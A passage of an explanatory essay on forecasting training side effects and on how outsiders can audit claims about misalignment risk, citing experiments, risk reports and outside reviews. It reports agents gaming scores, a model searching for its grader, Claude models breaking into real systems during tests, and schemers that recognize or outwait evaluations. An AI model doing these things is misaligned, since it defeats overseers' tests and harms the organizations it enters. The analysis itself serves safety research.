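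| Target | Before training | Predicted after training | Actual after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of the effect for three of the four targets and its approximate size for two. For New York, the data had the opposite of the intended effect, and so did ordinary data. Filters based on keywords or on a language model's judgment of the text predicted none of the effects, so the method detects something that readers miss.

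These weren't strictly forecasts, though, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer can't know before training which value will work best. On another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted a panda rate of 23.2%, but the actual rate was 63.4%.

The method also predicted how four ordinary-looking datasets would change the rate of unsafe answers, which was 40.75% before training. It correctly predicted an increase for all four but ranked them badly. It predicted the highest rates for the two instruction-following datasets, 47.25% and 52.10%, but their actual rates were the lowest, at 41.85% and 44.85%. Training on secure code produced the highest actual rate, 47.85%. A developer who used these predictions to choose the safest dataset would have chosen one of the two with the highest actual rates.

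### Forecasts for new data and stronger models

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to the kind of record the dispute needs. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. This gave them over 5,000 questions, each about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular failure noticeably more common than harmless training would. They held back the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test, so each forecast in it concerned both a stronger model and new data.

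The measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure grew than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen leading language models, asked directly for a probability, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting their own behavior scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

A purpose-built forecaster scored 0.801. It combined four numbers that are available before training:

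- how often this kind of failure had grown in past training runs
- how consistently the data push towards this failure
- how strongly the data push towards any failure
- how often the model already fails in this way

One language model searched the dataset for corrupting patterns and wrote a report, and another used the report to assign the two scores for the data. A simple statistical formula then turned the four numbers into a probability. The formula relied almost entirely on how strongly the data push towards any failure. Failures grew about as often as the formula predicted.

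This is real forecasting, and it worked on models stronger than those the forecaster had learned from, but it is not yet accurate enough for a safety argument. The failure grew in about 22% of the test cases. On a version of the test where half the cases were bad in this way, the forecaster got 69.7% right. If it misses bad cases and flags good ones at the same rate, then when 22% of cases are bad, about 11% of those it clears will still be bad. To lower that to 1% with the same number of false alarms, it would have to miss only one bad case in forty, instead of about three in ten.

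The forecasts also cover a narrow kind of situation, very different from one in which a model could seize power. Each failure rate came from 200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a model would praise a plan to put all one's savings into risky investments. When Chen and colleagues used the forecaster to remove suspicious examples from a collection of ordinary conversations, models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. But when an AI auditor probed GPT-4.1 in longer conversations, the benefit was too small to be sure of. The training runs used only 1,000 examples each, with no reinforcement learning.

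### How training one trait changes others

A developer usually trains for a trait she wants and worries about what else will change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied these side effects systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, including cooperativeness, honesty and a desire for power, then measured all the others. They used three models (Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B) and up to four methods, two that changed only the prompt and two that trained the model.

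The intended effects were easy to predict. The chosen trait moved noticeably in the right direction in 216 of 240 runs. Side effects were on average about a quarter as large, and much harder to predict. The table shows how well several kinds of forecast ranked the side effects of fine-tuning on example answers, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance:

| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the side effects |
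|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| A prompt asking the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's own prediction | 0.23 |

Claude's best set of forecasts got the direction right 64% of the time, and the models predicting their own side effects were right 60% of the time. Random guessing between up and down would be right about 50% of the time. The best method, by contrast, needs no theory of values and predicts that what happened to other models will happen to this one.

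That helps the critics, since it shows that people can sometimes make useful predictions without describing how a model works. But the developer of the world's most capable model has no comparable model to copy from. The correlation was also lower between training methods, at only 0.42 between the side effects of training on example answers and those of reinforcement learning. Most developers use both methods in sequence, so they can't treat tests of one as tests of the other.

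Some side effects were the opposite of what a sensible person would guess. Training models to be cooperative made them more punitive and raised their willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. Training them to claim that they are sentient raised their drive for self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Both effects appeared in all three models. Hunter and colleagues also tested whether developers could find such links by training a model to be bad and noting which good traits changed. This hardly worked with example answers, where the correlation was 0.18.

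Much of the change didn't depend on the chosen trait. Almost any fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base version, so it claimed sentience more often, showed less concern for the user and refused fewer harmful requests. This pattern is useful because developers can expect it in advance, but worrying because training unrelated to safety may undo earlier safety training.

Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run, so some of the apparent unpredictability may be due to the random seed. Some of the side effects may also come from the example answers, which never show one trait in isolation.

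### Preventing a side effect with a prompt

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to prevent a failure. In what they call inoculation prompting, Tan and colleagues put an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait at the start of each training example, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. Suppose the training data contain correct answers to math problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. She adds "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. The trained model answers new questions in English, and often still in capitals.

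The researchers' explanation is that training changes a model so that it gives the training examples a higher probability. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general. They applied the same reasoning to emergent misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it still learned to write insecure code, but the broader misbehavior almost disappeared. The same prompt also reduced the broader misbehavior caused by training on examples of a model gaming its measure of success, and by training on the data about unpopular tastes.

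This explanation also accounts for the finding that insecure code with an educational purpose does no harm, but that finding came first, so it can't count as a successful prediction. A more demanding test used invented associations. The researchers trained a Qwen model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". If the explanation is right, those prompts should then work as inoculations, even though nothing about the name Bob suggests Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had an effect in the predicted direction, but a much weaker one.

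Small differences in wording also matter, and nobody has worked out why. For insecure code, prompts that mention "malice" work better than prompts that only mention being "evil". A later prompt about writing code can bring the misalignment back, even though the prompt is harmless and did not appear in training.

Later work adds to these doubts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites warnings from two other studies. In one, inoculation made two of six models more compliant with explicit requests for the behavior it was supposed to prevent. In the other, three methods used in real products reduced misbehavior overall, but some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless prompts. When Jose and Stastny used documents instead of prompts to present cheating as acceptable, misbehavior increased.

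A developer could easily conclude that misbehavior is gone when it has only moved to other contexts. If her tests include none of those contexts, the scores will look as good as if it were gone. Tan and colleagues take care to distinguish inoculation from making a model unlearn something.

### What pretraining text teaches a model about AI

The studies so far changed a model's behavior after pretraining. People have also worried that models could learn to misbehave during pretraining, from the many stories and articles in which AIs do. Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested it by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented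 documents about AIs in dangerous situations. The AIs behaved well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. They wrote the invented documents about only some of these scenarios, so the rest test whether the effect carries over:

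| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios in the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The hypothesis came before the experiment, so it counts as a forecast, and it was right about the direction of the effect for the scenarios in the documents. Only the good examples carried over to other scenarios, and they did so very well. Nobody seems to have predicted that good examples would have six times the effect of bad ones.

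Next, all four models went through the same later training, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about good AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had read about bad AIs now also did better than the model trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what someone would have predicted from its pretraining data alone. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that reading about a lot of bad behavior early may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

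This is one of the better results for critics. A fairly easy change to the data had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios and survived later training. Changing only the last 10% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. But all the scenarios were written choices between two options, so the models had nothing to gain. Good pretraining also didn't protect the models from later misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that all four kinds of model in the same study became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had started out best.

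### Repairing failures by trial and error

A developer may not need good predictions if she can find and fix failures quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known problems, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small model, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and shared their scores. Each problem had three to five tests that the agents could use to improve their methods and one that they never saw. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

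For all ten problems, the agents' best method did better than no treatment on the hidden test. The improvements also appeared when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of a set of open-ended conversations designed to bring out the problem. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the results didn't carry over, which suggests that varying the tests helps here, as varying the coin's position did in the game.

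The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. On all seven problems for which people had ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, who tried about 150 methods per problem and could learn from each, while the people could not test theirs, but it does show how much trial and error can achieve. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This brought the model's safety score to 65%, close to the released version's 72% after Anthropic's full safety training.

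The agents rarely needed to predict what would work, because they could measure the result and try again. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

The approach needs a test for each problem, so it can't work on problems nobody knows about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in harder research, where people can't easily judge the results, even honest agents may make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, which would leave everyone confident in an unsafe model.

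### Whether finding and fixing failures is enough

Critics can point out that emergent misalignment shocked researchers at first, but within about eight months they had formed an idea of its cause and found that a single sentence in the training data could prevent most of it. Proponents can answer that each explanation came after the surprise it explained, and that the researchers who produced these fixes continue to be surprised. Hunter and colleagues write that the research community has repeatedly failed to foresee how models generalize, and conclude that generalization "remains hard to predict".

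Both are accurate about the history. For a claim about odds, what matters is how often a serious failure gets through, which depends on noticing failures as well as on fixing them:

P(harm) = P(failure) × [P(missed) + P(noticed) × P(not fixed)]

Here "missed" means that nobody notices the failure before it does serious harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious failure, developers notice 90% of such failures in time, and they fix 95% of those they notice. The risk of a serious failure that goes unfixed is then 2.9%. If they fixed every failure they noticed, the risk would fall only to 2%. If they noticed every failure but fixed only 95%, it would fall to 1%.

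The experiments give good evidence that researchers can reduce many failures once they have a test for them. They give much less evidence about whether researchers will notice a failure in the first place, and that evidence isn't encouraging. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident, and no one could have detected a love of cats by reading a list of numbers. Both failures were easy to see once someone asked the model a few questions, but a scheming model would try to hide its failure. The critics' record of successful repairs is therefore weakest for the failure that proponents worry about most.

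The experiments only partly support the proponents' demand for a mechanism. A rough account of what goes on inside models did help with prediction. Chen and colleagues based their forecaster's most useful number on the idea that bad data push a model towards a generally bad character, and the inoculation researchers' account correctly predicted the effect of "You are Bob". But neither account comes close to the full description of the desired model that a training goal requires, and Hunter and colleagues got better predictions by copying results from other models than from any theory they tried. There is also no sign that specifying a training goal would have warned anyone about insecure code, since the safety researchers in the survey could already have asked which unwanted models might fit the data.

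A developer can usually predict the direction in which training will move the trait she is training for, but much less often the direction of its side effects. She can sometimes predict the size of the change, mostly when she has results from similar models. The effects of training have carried over well to new situations in a few cases, such as training on documents about good AIs, but in others they have carried over poorly or reversed. The evidence on higher capability comes from modest steps. For example, a forecaster that learned from weaker models worked on GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 156 on an index of capabilities, repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that scored 158.

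In their paper on automated researchers, Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster on successive generations of models, so that it learns to predict each generation's new failures from what was known about the previous one. This would test the most important kind of prediction, but evidence would accumulate slowly, because each generation provides only one real test of whether the method still works on a more capable model. If the forecaster were right about ten generations in a row, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it is right more than 74% of the time.

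## Whether outsiders can audit a claim about odds

A regulator who must decide about a release this year can't wait ten generations of models for ten correct forecasts. She can't rely on the developer's estimate of the odds either, since the developer wants to sell the model. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the company who checks its claims, needs evidence that she can gather or verify herself. Most of that evidence will come from samples, either of one model's behavior in many situations or of many models from one training setup. People easily mistake evidence about one model for evidence about the setup.

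### Many situations or many models

If a model fails in a fraction f of situations, and the auditor tries n situations at random, then

P(no failures) = (1 − f)ⁿ

When some value of f makes this probability less than 5%, a clean record would be very surprising, so she can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The highest value she can't rule out is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit of three failures per million miles for the self-driving car came from this rule. For small samples the rule gives slightly too high a figure, so this table uses the exact formula:

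| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An auditor can easily run 3,000 test conversations, because each one takes little compute. If all of them go well, she can say with 95% confidence that this model fails in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations of the same kind. But if she wants to know what share of models from the setup are unsafe, each trial is a whole training run. After 20 clean runs, up to 14% of the models could still be unsafe at the same confidence level. A frontier developer usually has only one run to show her, and after one clean run the unsafe share could be as high as 95%. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, which a 1% limit over a hundred independent models required, the developer would have to train about 30,000 models and have all of them turn out safe.

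More conversations don't make up for too few runs. An auditor who holds 3,000 conversations with each of 20 models has 60,000 conversations but only 20 trials of the setup. She also has to judge each model correctly. If failures are common to all runs, she could learn whether the setup fails by judging one model with certainty, but a flaw in her method would mislead her about all 20.

### Rare failures

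A limit of 1 in 1,000 is weak for a product with many users. At that failure rate, a model that holds a million conversations a day would fail in a thousand of them. The worst failures may also require unusual circumstances. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations gives a model an opportunity to misuse a company's servers, a random sample of 3,000 conversations will include no such opportunity about three times out of four.

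The auditor can do better if she divides situations into kinds and tests the dangerous kinds on purpose:

failure rate in use = sum, over all kinds of situation, of (share of use × failure rate in that kind)

Suppose she builds 3,000 tests in which the model could misuse the servers, and it never does. Its failure rate in such situations is then at most 1 in 1,000. Such situations make up only 1 in 10,000 conversations, so these failures happen in at most 1 in 10 million. With random sampling, she would have needed 30 million clean conversations to show the same thing. But she has to know how common the dangerous situations are, and her tests have to resemble the real ones. She also learns nothing about kinds of situations she didn't think to list.

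A measured failure rate depends heavily on which situations one counts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought Claude could have gone online, and found three incidents. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same three incidents and a fourth that the company already knew about by then, but nothing else as severe.

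Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Both rates are correct, though they differ by a factor of about 2,500. All four incidents happened in tests built by a single outside partner, so the lower rate mostly reflects how rarely Claude was in that position. The higher rate is a better measure of how Claude behaves when it has a real target and thinks it is in a simulation. Even that rate is too low if many of the 141,000 transcripts gave Claude no real opportunity.

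The limit an audit can place on the failure rate depends on what share of failures the auditor notices. If a scan notices only a fraction d of failures, finding none in n transcripts limits the failure rate to 3/(n × d), so a scan that misses half of the failures doubles the limit. The company's first scan missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts adds another risk, because if Claude models tended to excuse such behavior, the reviewer would too.

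### What a passed test is worth

For a single release, an auditor might hope to ignore the setup and just test the model in front of her. But what she should conclude from a passed test depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe beforehand:

odds of unsafe after a pass = odds of unsafe before × (share of unsafe models that pass ÷ share of safe models that pass)

Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and a test catches 80% of unsafe models and passes every safe one. Out of a thousand such models, 50 are unsafe and 10 of those pass, along with all 950 safe ones. So 10 of the 960 models that pass are unsafe, and a pass lowers the risk from 5% to about 1%.

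The 5% is a claim about odds over training outcomes. A pessimist who starts with a 50% chance that the model is unsafe ends at 17% after the same pass. The pessimist and someone who starts at 5% can agree that a pass divides the odds of an unsafe model by five and still disagree about whether to release the model. An auditor who tests the model therefore still has to judge the developer's claim about the setup.

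The calculation also assumes that unsafe models don't know when to behave. If all of them recognize the test and behave well in it, they pass as often as safe models do, and the risk stays at 5%. The table shows what happens when only some do, and whether more tests help. It assumes that each test catches 80% of the unsafe models that don't recognize it, independently of the other tests:

| Unsafe models that recognize the tests | Risk after one pass | Risk after ten passes |
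|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | less than 1 in 100 million |
| Half | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Ten passed tests are very strong evidence that a model is safe if no unsafe model can recognize a test. If half of unsafe models can, the risk that the model is unsafe falls only from 3.1% after the first pass to 2.6% after the tenth, and a thousand more passes would hardly lower it further.

An auditor also needs a source for the 80%. She has to try the test on models she already knows are unsafe, which researchers usually make deliberately. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective. The objective was to give whatever answers the scoring models used in training would rate highly, including answers that exploited those models' errors. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three teams that could examine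 the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed.

Only one team was in that position, so the exercise is weak evidence about what outsiders can find by conversation alone, though it suggests that they should ask for more access. It also gives no catch rate, because there was only one planted objective. If auditors found 16 of 20 planted objectives, they could be 95% confident that their true catch rate was between 56% and 94%. A developer who started with a 5% risk would then still have a risk of between 0.3% and 2.2% after a pass. Planted objectives may also be easier or harder to find than those that training produces by accident, and nobody can measure the difference without a collection of models that became schemers that way.

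### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by how often the model mentions this possibility in its written reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) described its growth in tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. His team first saw it appear unprompted in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In an experimental OpenAI model, it rose from 2% early in a long reinforcement learning run to 20.6% late in it. That model also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. *Claude Mythos*, Rathod's (2026) personal blog post about Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of 29% for that model. Because these figures come from different tests, they are better evidence that evaluation awareness has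 increased than of how much it has increased.

Discarding the 20.6% of trials in which the model mentioned a test would leave 2,382 of 3,000 and raise the upper limit on its failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800. Auditors could accept that if the discarded trials were a random selection and the model always wrote down its suspicions. But a model is more likely to suspect a test when someone offers it a suspiciously good chance to misbehave, and auditors need those trials most. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down, and Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the remaining 80%.

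There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes how models behave. Covert misbehavior increased when Hobbhahn's team and OpenAI deleted a model's reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning into other transcripts. Neither change eliminated the difference between good and bad behavior, so awareness of being tested only partly explained it. When Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

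It isn't clear how developers could get rid of evaluation awareness. In one short training run, researchers removed every example in which the model mentioned a test, and awareness still went up. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might only make the awareness less visible. Realistic tests are also hard to build because models hold false beliefs about the world. In one test, Hobbhahn's team told an OpenAI model about its successor, but the model didn't believe the successor existed until the team rewrote the whole setup.

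Some schemers could also evade every realistic test. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) gives an example from Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. The model could check the factors with a single multiplication, but testers couldn't produce them, so it would pass every test that anyone can build today, and no number of passed tests would be evidence that a model isn't this kind of schemer.

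A schemer that cautious would also behave well in nearly all its real opportunities to cause harm, so it is fairly harmless while the primes stay unknown. The practical danger is a model that waits for something less extreme, such as access to more computers than any tester would pay for. The example still shows why the 3/n rule can't settle a dispute about scheming. The rule covers only situations like those in the sample, and a schemer misbehaves when it notices a situation that differs from them.

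### Testing the developer's understanding

Hubinger sorts tests by what an auditor must assume in order to trust them. He separates tests of what a model can do if it tries from tests of what it is inclined to do:

| What the auditor does | What she has to assume |
|---|---|
| Watches the model do chosen tasks | The model isn't gaming the test |
| Trains the model on a task by reinforcement learning, then tests it | The model doesn't avoid the actions that training would reward |
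| Trains the model on worked examples of a task, then tests it | The model can't control how training changes it |
| Examines how well the developer understands the model | Unknown |

The two methods that involve extra training are harder for a model to cheat, because training discourages it from pretending to be incompetent. Hubinger expects the version with worked examples to stay reliable until models are well beyond human ability. But these methods show what a model can learn to do, not what it would choose to do by default. To learn about its inclinations, an auditor can either observe the model, which can game the test, or use the method in the table's last row, where Hubinger lists the required assumption only as three question marks.

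His case for the last row is in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). Checking a finished model for deception requires outwitting a capable model that is trying to avoid detection. Preventing deception during training may be easier, because the model may not yet be trying to deceive anyone. So he would have auditors ask the developer what sort of model she got and why, and examine her reasons. The more capable the model, the more she would have to show. He would keep behavioral tests too, because they catch many other failures and might reveal an early model that schemes clumsily.

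Under this proposal, an outsider could grade a training story. Although Hubinger is the main proponent of mechanistic goals, he says he isn't asking for a standard that requires interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, and that any good training rationale should count. He wants the standard to be neutral about methods, partly because the methods will change and partly because more people would accept it.

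He also wants it to be strong enough to catch dangerous failures, and he admits that it isn't clear anyone has yet understood a model that well. An auditor therefore has no example of a passing answer. He considers three existing methods that might become part of a standard and finds fault with each:

- In causal scrubbing, researchers test an explanation of a network by disturbing the parts that it calls irrelevant. An explanation that says every part matters would pass trivially.
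- Games in which teams look for a planted problem measure how good the teams' tools are, not how well anyone understands the model that a company wants to release.
- A developer could predict how her model will behave in new situations. But success on predictions that auditors can check may not carry over to the ones they care about, and she could predict well without understanding anything, for instance by training a similar model and watching it.

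The objection to prediction has held up well, since Hunter and colleagues got their best forecasts of side effects by this shortcut of watching other models. Such forecasts may be good enough in familiar situations. But if a model might wait for a special opportunity, a similar model would wait too, so watching it beforehand would not show what either would do.

In comments on the essay, Hubinger suggests a looser standard, under which developers would have to explain every failure after it happened. A company that could explain all past failures might understand enough to prevent a future catastrophe. The cybersecurity incidents show how hard such explanations would be to judge. According to a list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence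 of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why it went on to break into them. An auditor would have to insist on an explanation for the break-ins and have some way to tell whether it was correct or merely plausible.

### Evidence that outsiders would accept

Even if a developer understood her model's internal workings, other people might not believe her. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes this argument about evidence that a model is misaligned. Suppose a detector trained on a model's internal activity reacts strongly whenever the model gets a fake chance to escape, but the model never does anything visibly wrong. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, doubts that this would persuade a company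 to withdraw the model. People who have to take expensive action will want an example of the model doing something bad that they can understand, and even that may not be enough.

Redwood still sees uses for such detectors. They can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, support one reading of a suspicious action over another, and, if they are robust enough, help researchers compare ways of preventing misalignment. But a thorough enough search might make any model look misaligned, so an auditor who presents one damning transcript should also report how many prompts she tried.

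The argument is about the evidence needed to condemn a model, whereas Hubinger is concerned with the evidence needed to clear one. Both can be right, so an auditor can't rely on good behavior to certify a model that may be gaming her tests, and a worrying signal from inside the model isn't enough to stop a release. One of Redwood's suggestions would help. A company could commit in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to take certain steps if a particular detector goes off. People would then debate whether the detector is convincing before anyone knew which model it would flag.

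### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

In some industries, developers have long had to present a safety case that outsiders can challenge step by step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage. Anthropic's reports on misalignment are among the closest things to a safety case for frontier AI. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of its two internal reviewers.

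The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. Its argument has almost the same structure as the calculation about a passed test. The table sets the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* beside the quantities they bear on:

| Quantity in the calculation | Claim | Grounds that the report gives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsafe model before testing | Prior expectations | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model |
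| What the tests found | Alignment assessment | No dangerous coherent goals, and only limited misalignment in particular contexts |
| Chance that an unsafe model passes anyway | Inability to undermine the assessment | Limited reliability on complex tasks, among others |

This is a claim about odds. None of the three claims is about how Claude arrives at its good behavior, and the report's conclusion doesn't depend on every model that fits some description being safe. The reasons based on training incentives resemble a training rationale, but they are more about the absence of a danger than about a specific mechanism.

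Much of the argument depends on the claim that the model couldn't have fooled its testers. An outsider can check this claim more easily than the others because it is about ability, which Hubinger thinks tests can measure. But the claim becomes less true as models improve, so a company that relies on it will need a different argument for a later model, even if the model's values haven't changed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company didn't plan to release Model 2, so outsiders couldn't test it without the company's help. The report divides the danger more finely than the earlier one, separating misalignment the company knows about from misalignment it doesn't, and pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in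 particular contexts. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence.

Most of the later claims need this one. An invented example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its models lack such abilities. If they do lack them, the risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and if they have them, it is 20%. The total is

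0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

and about two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the first claim is false. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend most of it there.

Four arguments support the report's claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, the particular training that the two models received, and the alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately good arguments can together make a very good one if they fail independently. If each has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is then 0.16%. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if bad ones would have been detected, and the alignment tests depend on the same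 assumption. Both arguments would fail if a model could hide its aims, and if all four shared such a weakness, the chance that they all fail could be as high as 20%.

Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and evaluation awareness might be more common. Abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which gives little assurance to anyone who distrusts Claude.

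The rating's recent history shows that it depends on how uncertain Anthropic is. On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new concerning properties. Six days later, the company disclosed the first three cybersecurity incidents. In August, it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says that the change reflects Anthropic's increased uncertainty after those disclosures.

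So the rating is a credence, and it changed because the company learned something. One of the incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before the report on that model. The company didn't identify it until August, and was still rating the risk as very low in July. The absence of bad news in earlier reports was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. This doesn't show that "low" is wrong, since the incidents were far from catastrophic and a company should raise its estimate after bad news.

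In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred to the August report for the reasons. That report describes the company's models as of July 15, so the argument for Opus 5.5 again depends partly on its resemblance to other models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds evidence about the model itself, reporting that it scored better than any earlier model on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. After the incidents, the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real events. These additions address the problem of unlisted situations, though only after those situations had caused trouble. If the model had behaved perfectly in 3,000 scenarios, the 3/n rule would still allow a failure in 1 of every 1,000 similar situations. To claim much better odds than that, the company needs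 its argument that the model couldn't be hiding something.

### What outside reviewers have been able to check

The main outside reviewer of these reports is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report, using nonpublic material from the company, public sources, and measurements of Claude models that it had made for other purposes. METR has also tried to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all joined the trial voluntarily.

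In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR examined the argument, including nonpublic material, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support that rating. An auditor can reach such a verdict without estimating the risk herself, by finding that the argument's steps don't lead to its conclusion. This may be the most useful thing outsiders can do with a claim about odds.

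For the August report, METR's access varied from part to part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. According to a heading in thezvi's newsletter, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

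METR saw much more for the section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive nonpublic data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Automated research is a different danger from misalignment, so the review is not direct evidence about Claude's values. But it shows that a reviewer with good access can agree with a company's overall rating and still dispute a finding on which later precautions may depend.

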